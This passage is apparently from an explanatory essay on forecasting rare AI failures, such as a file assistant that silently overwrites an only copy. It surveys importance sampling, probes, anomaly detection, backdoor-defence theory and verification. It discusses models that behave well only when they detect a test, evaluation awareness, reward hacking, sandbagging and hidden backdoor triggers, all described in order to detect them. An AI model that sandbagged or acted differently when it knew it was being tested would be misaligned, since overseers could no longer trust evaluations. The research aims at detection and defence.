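The *rank term* comes from fitting a line to only a few scores. On average, it raises the forecast for nearly every combination of sample sizes that a tester would use, partly because the highest score in a sample tends to lie further out than the point where the method plots it, which makes the line too shallow. The *curvature term* appears when the true relationship isn't straight, and it can raise or lower the forecast. The *occupancy term* is zero unless the deployment contains a rare, separate group of high-risk cases that the test happened to miss, in which case it makes the forecast too low.

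The usual error is therefore an overestimate, which fits the 34% rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. The file assistant is the exception. Suppose its developers measure, for 1,000 ordinary actions, the probability that it destroys data without asking. The ten highest scores might come from confusingly worded deletion requests, on which the assistant very occasionally fails to ask. A line through those scores forecasts how badly the assistant will handle the most confusing deletion request in a million, but it contains no information about overwriting. The 1,000 actions will probably include no overwrite of an only copy, while a million later actions will include about 20, and the assistant will destroy the file nearly every time.

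A near miss gives warning of a failure only if the two have something in common. A learned concept that is a different rule from the specification may produce no near misses, because it agrees with the specification everywhere outside the divergence set and fails consistently inside it. The assistant might still hesitate over a borderline action, such as moving one file onto another, and this would show up in the scores, but the developers can't count on it happening.

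Schwarzer and Niekum propose to change the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. From a pool of tasks, they repeatedly draw a small test set and a much larger deployment set. They fit the line to the small set, forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce

the sum, over the highest-scoring deployment tasks, of weight × (forecast score − actual score)²

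They call this quantity the *forecastability loss*. Used alone, it often made models predictable by making them worse, because a forecast that is too high becomes accurate if the failure rate rises to match it. They therefore blocked any adjustment that would increase the risk on a task.

Two small experiments tested this. In one, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, but a few, usually absent from the test set, contained text optimised by computer to make the model leak it. On passwords not used in training, training with this method cut the squared error in the forecast of the logarithm of the leak probability about 60-fold, which made the forecast about eight times closer. Ordinary training to keep the password secret cut the squared error less than 20-fold, with or without a statistical correction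 to the forecast. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely, but ordinary training changed the model's behaviour in unrelated conversations over a hundred times more.

The other experiment used an agent that crossed an eight-by-eight grid, where about one layout in 700 was full of traps. Training for forecastability reduced the squared error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training (15-fold). After a statistical correction, the reduction was 52-fold with forecastability training and 26-fold with ordinary training. The agent also did better on its worst layout than before.

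Both training pools contained the rare kind of failure, and the tests used new passwords with the same type of attack. To use this remedy on the file assistant, the developers would need a pool that included cases where it overwrote the only copy of a file, and a risk score that counted those cases as failures. By then they would already have found the fault. The remedy could help with a known type of failure that small tests tend to miss, but neither experiment shows that it can be used to predict an unknown type.

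### Importance sampling

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines *low probability estimation* as estimating, given an exact description of the inputs, how often a model's output will have some property when the rate is too low for random sampling to measure.

One solution is *importance sampling*, in which the tester deliberately draws the dangerous cases too often and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and G(x) its probability under the distribution that the tester chooses. After k tests,

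estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum of P(x)/G(x) over the tests that failed

Suppose the file assistant's tester makes half of the test actions overwrite the only copy of a file. Ordinarily one action in 50,000 does this, so each test that does gets a weight of (1/50,000)/(1/2), or 1/25,000. In 1,000 tests, about 500 overwrite an only copy, and the assistant fails on all of them. The weights of these failures add up to about 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true failure rate of 1 in 50,000.

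The estimate is correct on average only if the chosen distribution gives some probability to every input on which the model fails. In practice, it has to give those inputs substantial probability. If the model fails on overwrites but the tester draws extra deletions, the estimate will almost always be zero, and the tester will have no sign that it is wrong.

Wu and Hilton automated the choice of distribution for small language models with one, two or four layers. They defined eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often a particular word-piece would be the model's top prediction for what comes next. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They selected word-pieces with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

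One of the two importance sampling methods calculates how much each word-piece tends to favour the target at each position in the input, treating positions separately, and draws the favourable ones more often. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one word-piece at a time and spending more time on inputs where the target scores highly. This lets it find word-pieces that favour the target in combination. The random walk worked better on the larger models, probably because combinations matter more in them.

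### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

The same correction works when the prompt is fixed and the answer varies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

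To reduce the number of samples needed, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, which made it refuse less often. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the added vector is too strong, the unsafe version gives answers that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes unreliable. They therefore blended the two models, or let the unsafe one write only the start of an answer, and searched for the best combination.

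With 1,000 samples per request, the method's results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The comparison is imprecise for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about one failure when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

An accurate failure rate for one prompt can be a very poor guide to the rate for another prompt that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

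They then used the rates for 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

These forecasts were close to what happened. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

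Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of a model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They mix the word scores of the two versions in different proportions and measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly linearly as the safe model's share grows. For example, if the rate is 10% at a share of 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, the forecast for the safe model itself is 0.01%.

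On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and beat importance sampling. The task was to identify which requests, among those the model had refused 100 times out of 100, it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. This task tests how well the method ranks requests by danger, so its estimates of the actual rates could be less accurate than the 30-fold figure suggests. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings.

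In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use techniques from physicists' simulations of rare molecular events to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the change by a rule that favours unusual readability scores. They ran this with several strengths of preference and combined the results to estimate how common each kind of story would be without any preference. According to the paper's conference summary, eight million generated texts were enough to study stories that the model would write about once in a hundred trillion attempts. Ordinary sampling could not check a rate that low. The technique also requires a score that rises gradually towards the rare event, as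 readability does, so that the program can favour stories closer to it.

### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

Importance sampling has to find failures before it can weight them, so it is at least as hard as searching for them. Wu and Hilton point out that we can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that produces one particular output is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2^256 by treating the function as random.

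*Activation extrapolation* applies similar reasoning to a model's internal activity. The tester runs the model on random inputs, records the activity, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activity just before the output into two parts and assumes they vary independently. It can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,000 real inputs yield over four billion artificial combinations. Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in each part, and each of these values occurs in one input in 1,000. A sample of 65,000 inputs probably contains no case with both, but it contains about 65 of each, enough to estimate that they coincide once in a million inputs if the two parts are independent.

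In Wu and Hilton's experiments, both importance sampling methods did better than this method, and all three did better than ordinary sampling. An even simpler method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same rate every time.

That ranking depends partly on how the researchers kept score. Their measure becomes infinite if a method returns an estimate of zero, as importance sampling does when it finds no failures. They dealt with this by adjusting each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule that avoids the adjustment. For a true rate u and an estimate v, the penalty is

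the integral from u to v of (t − u) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when v is zero. The tester uses α to set the penalty for guessing too low relative to guessing too high. With α at 1.5 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. With α at 2, the low estimate gets nearly five times the penalty, and the measure is Wu and Hilton's when ε is zero. An additional weight keeps the penalty for being off by a given factor about the same whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

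They also introduce an estimation method that uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw many examples of internal activity from a distribution fitted to the model's real activity.
2. Score each one by how close it comes to producing the target output.
3. Discard those below a threshold, and record the share that remain.
4. Copy the survivors and move the copies around at random, without letting any fall below the threshold.
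5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the examples produce the target.
6. Multiply the recorded shares together.

If a tenth of the examples survive in each of six rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, even though no round involved an event rarer than one in ten.

Parulekar and Liu tested this on Wu and Hilton's models and targets. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer that bias, but someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms might not.

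The lowest true rates are uncertain, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. Methods that use a model's internal activity can also reach states that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu say that their method is not a way to certify a model as safe, and it has not been tested on models larger than the four-layer model.

### Recognising failures and predicting inputs

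Every method in this section needs an automatic way to recognise a failure, because nobody can read millions of answers. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about Wu and Hilton's research, gives the example of a "catastrophe detector" that identifies whether an action would cause large-scale harm. For the file assistant, a short script could check whether the old contents still exist somewhere and whether the assistant asked first. But if the script checks only for deleted files, it will miss contents lost in other ways, just as the assistant does, and a better estimation method will only estimate the wrong rate more precisely.

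The check's error rate also has to be lower than the model's failure rate. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge and acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes. When real failures are rare, a few false alarms can outnumber them, as with automated auditors. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because the judge can also misjudge answers from the unsafe version.

The tester also needs a usable description of future inputs. Wu and Hilton had an exact one because they invented the inputs, and Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source. For a product, developers might use a log of past requests or a program that imitates users. But if the file assistant is later used to merge archives, where one action in ten overwrites the only copy of a file, an estimate based on the old server's log will be 5,000 times too low.

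Some of the work carries over if the tester keeps two numbers separate:

failure rate = how often the case comes up × how often the model fails when it does

The assistant fails on every overwrite in either job, so the tester only has to replace 1 in 50,000 with 1 in 10. This works for a case the tester has already identified. For unknown cases, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive in use, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophe under it. They have in mind a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Any particular dangerous input would be extremely improbable under such a distribution, so the methods might have to estimate rates far below one in a billion.

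## Evidence from inside the model

Suppose one file assistant asks for confirmation when a command deletes something, and another asks when a change can't be undone. They agree on 99.998% of the company's actions, so a tester who sees only their outputs probably can't tell them apart. But they have to process even an ordinary save differently, because only the second has to check whether another copy exists. A tester who can examine that processing might identify the wrong rule before anybody loses a file.

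### Predicting a rule from ordinary inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The strings to accept were properly nested, like "(()())", and the strings to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Two rules fit all of these strings:

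- *counting*: accept a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones;
- *nesting*: accept it if, in addition, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the string.

The rules disagree about strings such as "())(", which never appeared in training. All the models scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, some models accepted nearly everything, others rejected nearly everything, and a third group accepted a string whenever it began with an opening parenthesis. The third group can't have relied on that rule for ordinary strings, where it would have scored only about 75%, so their behaviour on ordinary strings didn't reveal that they would follow it elsewhere.

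The researchers then examined *attention heads*, components that determine how much weight the network gives to each earlier symbol. Some heads distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions, which is the information the nesting rule requires. Li and colleagues identified these heads using only ordinary strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the separating strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of those strings had such a head, so its presence was more informative than its absence.

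The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less closely, but models with the more common type followed it more closely. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed behaviour on the separating strings. An experiment on ordinary inputs can therefore make a mechanism look unimportant even when it has a large effect on rare ones.

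This is good evidence that internal activity can reveal a difference that ordinary scores don't show. But Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules and could check their method on hundreds of models. The file assistant's developers have one model, and if nobody has thought about overwriting, they don't know which two rules to compare.

### Training a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. As the assistant reads a command, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold t:

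answer "yes" if w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > t

Training chooses the weights and the threshold so that the probe's answers match the labels on a set of examples.

Suppose the developers want a probe for "cannot be undone" and only two of the assistant's activations matter. One is 3 when the action deletes something and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 when the action can't be undone and 0 otherwise.

| Action | First activation | Second activation |
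|---|---|---|
| Renaming a folder | 0 | 0 |
| Permanently deleting a file | 3 | 1 |
| Overwriting an only copy | 0 | 1 |

If the training examples include only renamings and permanent deletions, many different probes classify them all correctly. A common choice is the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which here answers "yes" if

3a₁ + a₂ > 5

The total is 0 for a renaming and 10 for a deletion, so the probe classifies both correctly. The total for the overwrite is only 1, so the probe classifies the overwrite as an action that can be undone, even though the second activation contains the correct answer. Adding ten thousand more renamings and deletions would not change this, because in these examples an action deletes something exactly when it cannot be undone. The labels therefore fit both concepts, and the probe's training data has the same ambiguity as the assistant's.

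The developers can fix this by adding examples that fit only one of the two concepts. Moving a file to a Trash folder gives activations of 3 and 0, and sending an email gives 0 and 1. With both in the training data, the probe with the widest gap answers "yes" if a₂ is more than ½, and it classifies the overwrite correctly. The developers didn't have to think of overwriting, only of some irreversible action that isn't a deletion. However, this works only if the network represents the irreversibility of emails and of overwrites in the same way, which it may not.

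Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a similar check on a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern might have represented bridges in general or famous landmarks, so the researchers who found it also checked that it was strongest only when the Golden Gate Bridge itself was involved.

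Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the assistant uses it. The assistant might register that an overwrite can't be undone and still base its decision on deletion. A tester can check this by changing the model's internal activity directly. Forcing the bridge pattern to ten times its usual maximum made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. A tester could likewise raise the "deletes" activation during an ordinary save, and then raise the "cannot be undone" activation instead. If the assistant asks for permission only in the first case, its decision probably depends on deletion, and the tester has learned this without overwriting anything. Such results need caution, because in the parentheses experiments the effects of disabling attention on ordinary strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on the separating strings.

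### How well probes transfer

Probes for truth are an early example of the problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and how others later found that these probes failed on simple changes such as negation. The probes may have been detecting something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

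Probes for harmful requests showed a related weakness in an October 2026 test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained them on models from four families and applied them to later versions of the same models. They separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, although the direction in the activations that corresponded to harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would. A threshold that worked on one dataset also did not carry over to another. The probes therefore transferred better to new versions of a model than to new kinds of prompt, which a tester looking for rare cases needs them to handle.

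Some of this loss may be avoidable. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets that the probes had not been trained on. When a probe used only a few well-chosen directions of variation from its training data, it did nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset. They had a language model choose the directions by looking at the examples with the highest and lowest activity along each one and judging whether the contrast would apply to deception elsewhere. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging.

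Long inputs can also be a problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes performed poorly on long texts and many-turn conversations, both of which are normal when an assistant works through a long list of files.

When a probe fails on new inputs, the model's activity may still contain the information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes this point about its own probes, whose accuracy fell when the researchers removed the numbering from a text. In the example of the two activations, the first probe misclassified the overwrite even though a better probe could have read the answer from the same activity.

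Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it. The file assistant may produce no comparable signal when it overwrites a file, because it isn't departing from any rule it has learned.

### A claimed bound on the number of samples

Srivastava, whose lower bounds apply to testers who see only outputs, also gives a sample size for testers who have a probe. The tester draws m inputs from actual use, to estimate how often the dangerous case comes up, and another m from the test distribution, to estimate the loss it causes. According to the paper, it is enough to have

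m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε_R²)) · log(12/η)

where

- γ is the quality of the probe, which equals the share of dangerous cases it flags plus the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone, minus 1;
- ε_R is the largest acceptable error in the estimate of the average loss in use; and
- η is the acceptable probability of a larger error.

A probe that does no better than chance has a γ of 0, and a perfect one has a γ of 1. Suppose the assistant now merges archives, and a probe for overwrites of an only copy is right 90% of the time on both kinds of action, so γ is 0.8. Estimating the assistant's average loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 62,000 actions from each source. Estimating it to within 1 in 50,000 would take about 385 billion.

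The result assumes that the probe is informative and that the tester knows its error rates. Measuring how often a probe catches overwrites requires examples of overwrites, so the tester must already have identified the problem. The result also assumes access to data from actual use. If the tester can mark the actions in that data, marking about 740 of them is enough to estimate the average loss to within five percentage points at the same confidence, without any probe. The probe would be useful mainly when running it takes much less effort than marking.

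The proof also contains a mistake. Suppose overwrites make up a tenth of the actions in both samples and always cause a loss of 1, while other actions cause none, so the true average loss is 0.1. With the 90% probe, Srivastava's estimate approaches 0.012 as the samples grow, because its correction for the probe's errors doesn't account for how many actions the probe flagged. A better correction wouldn't fix the more basic problem that there is a 29% chance that 62,000 actions from the old server include no overwrite of an only copy, in which case they contain no information about the loss such an overwrite causes.

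### Detecting unusual processing

A tester who can't name the dangerous concept can instead look for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags an action that a model takes for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can say what the reasons are. A simple version works like this:

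1. Run the model on inputs that people trust it to handle correctly, and record its activations.
2. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together.
3. For each new input, measure how far its activations a are from the mean, and flag the input if the distance is too large.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

√( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

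For a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this measure to the outputs of probes on every layer of a model. Activation extrapolation also fits a distribution to internal activity, but it estimates an overall failure rate, whereas an anomaly detector classifies each input as normal or anomalous.

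*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses when such detection is possible in principle. In the paper's game, an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the *trigger*, and the same almost everywhere else. A defender must then recognise the trigger when given it as an input. The trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker can't pick the input where a change is easiest to hide.

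One defence is to train a learner on the function's outputs for random inputs, since nearly all of these outputs are unchanged, and then compare the learner's prediction for the new input with the function's actual output. A mismatch suggests a trigger. Christiano and colleagues prove that with unlimited computing power, whether a defence is possible depends essentially on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions. With limited computing power, any class that is efficiently learnable also has an efficient defence, but the reverse is false, since decision trees of moderate size are easier to defend than to learn. For circuits of moderate size, they use a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs to show that no efficient defence exists. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so we shouldn't expect a detector that works for every possible network, though one might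 still work for networks that come from ordinary training.

The theory fits the file assistant less well than it fits a program that adds correctly except on one pair of numbers. The assistant goes ahead with an overwrite, and a learner trained on its answers to renamings, saves and deletions would probably predict that. The overwrite follows the assistant's rule, so there is no mismatch to detect.

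Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two groups apart on harder questions with names absent from the detectors' training data.

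The table gives the average score on some of the tasks. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen "Bob" question as more unusual than a randomly chosen "Alice" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

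The best detectors were perfect on addition. Detectors did badly on the population task, which was unusually hard to judge because its easy and hard questions had very different proportions of "true" answers. But they also did badly on sentiment, where the models had clearly learned the faulty rule. Detectors that used activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so running several of them would add little protection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before high-stakes use.

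False alarms need not be a serious problem for the file assistant, because it can respond to an alarm by asking the user, and a needless question is only a minor inconvenience. The greater worry is that the detector may miss the overwrite. The assistant probably handles an overwrite much like any other save, so the detector can flag it only if the absence of another copy affects the activations.

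### Proofs about a network

*Formal verification* means proving that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. With neural networks, the simplest method works out the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes

max(0, 2a − b)

where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Its output must then lie between 0 and 2. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for each final score. If the lowest possible score for "ask" is above the highest possible score for "go ahead", the network asks on every input in the set.

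The ranges tend to become too wide as the layers accumulate. If one unit passes on a and another subtracts it, the result is always 0, but a method that treats the two values as if they were independent gives a range from −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this by considering separately, for each unit, the case where its output is zero and the case where it is positive. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, so the program has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

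In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used an exact method to verify properties of networks of that size, designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they typically prove only that small changes to a particular picture will not change its label.

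*Compact proofs* use an understanding of how a model works to shorten a proof about its accuracy. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The most direct proof runs the model on every possible input. This is feasible for four numbers between 0 and 63, which give about 17 million inputs, but the number of inputs grows too quickly for it to work on larger problems. A shorter proof might show that the model usually attends to the largest number, then bound how much the other numbers can interfere. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful understanding of the model led to tighter bounds, but that many small, unstructured errors added up and weakened the bounds.

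These models are tiny compared with a language model that has billions of parameters. A guarantee about average accuracy may also be too weak for rare cases, since a model proven right on at least 95% of inputs could still have a fault that affects one input in 50,000.

A proof also needs a formal specification, and "cannot be undone" is harder to define exactly than "the largest of these numbers". If the developers proved that the assistant always asks before a command called "delete", the proof would be correct, but the assistant would still overwrite files without asking. Requiring it to ask whenever no other file on the server has the same contents would fail if the only other copy were in a temporary folder that the server empties every night. The developers could avoid proving anything about the network by verifying a separate program that checks for a second copy before any overwrite,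 but they would still have to define what counts as a copy.

### What interpretability teams use now

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team used to mainly try to understand a network's mechanisms fully, which has proved difficult (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Turning internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic's production monitors now build on tools that do this, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

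One reason for the change at Anthropic is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, and the explanation often depends on what a model was representing internally when it acted.

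*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for turning a model's activations into readable text. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated such recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely mentioned it in most of them. This helps a tester judge whether an assistant's behaviour in a test will carry over to real work.

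The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A description of an overwrite might also omit that no other copy exists, if that makes little difference to the reconstruction. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies a related tool, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It reports that further training can make these models miss specific concepts that ordinary probes can still detect in the activations.

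Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks in detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that most neurons in large language models have one main job. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Mowshowitz considers the work important but partly overstated. If the estimate is right, the file assistant's developers might easily find a neuron whose main job is to detect deletions. They would still have to check whether one of its offshoots responds to overwriting, because a summary of main jobs would leave that out.
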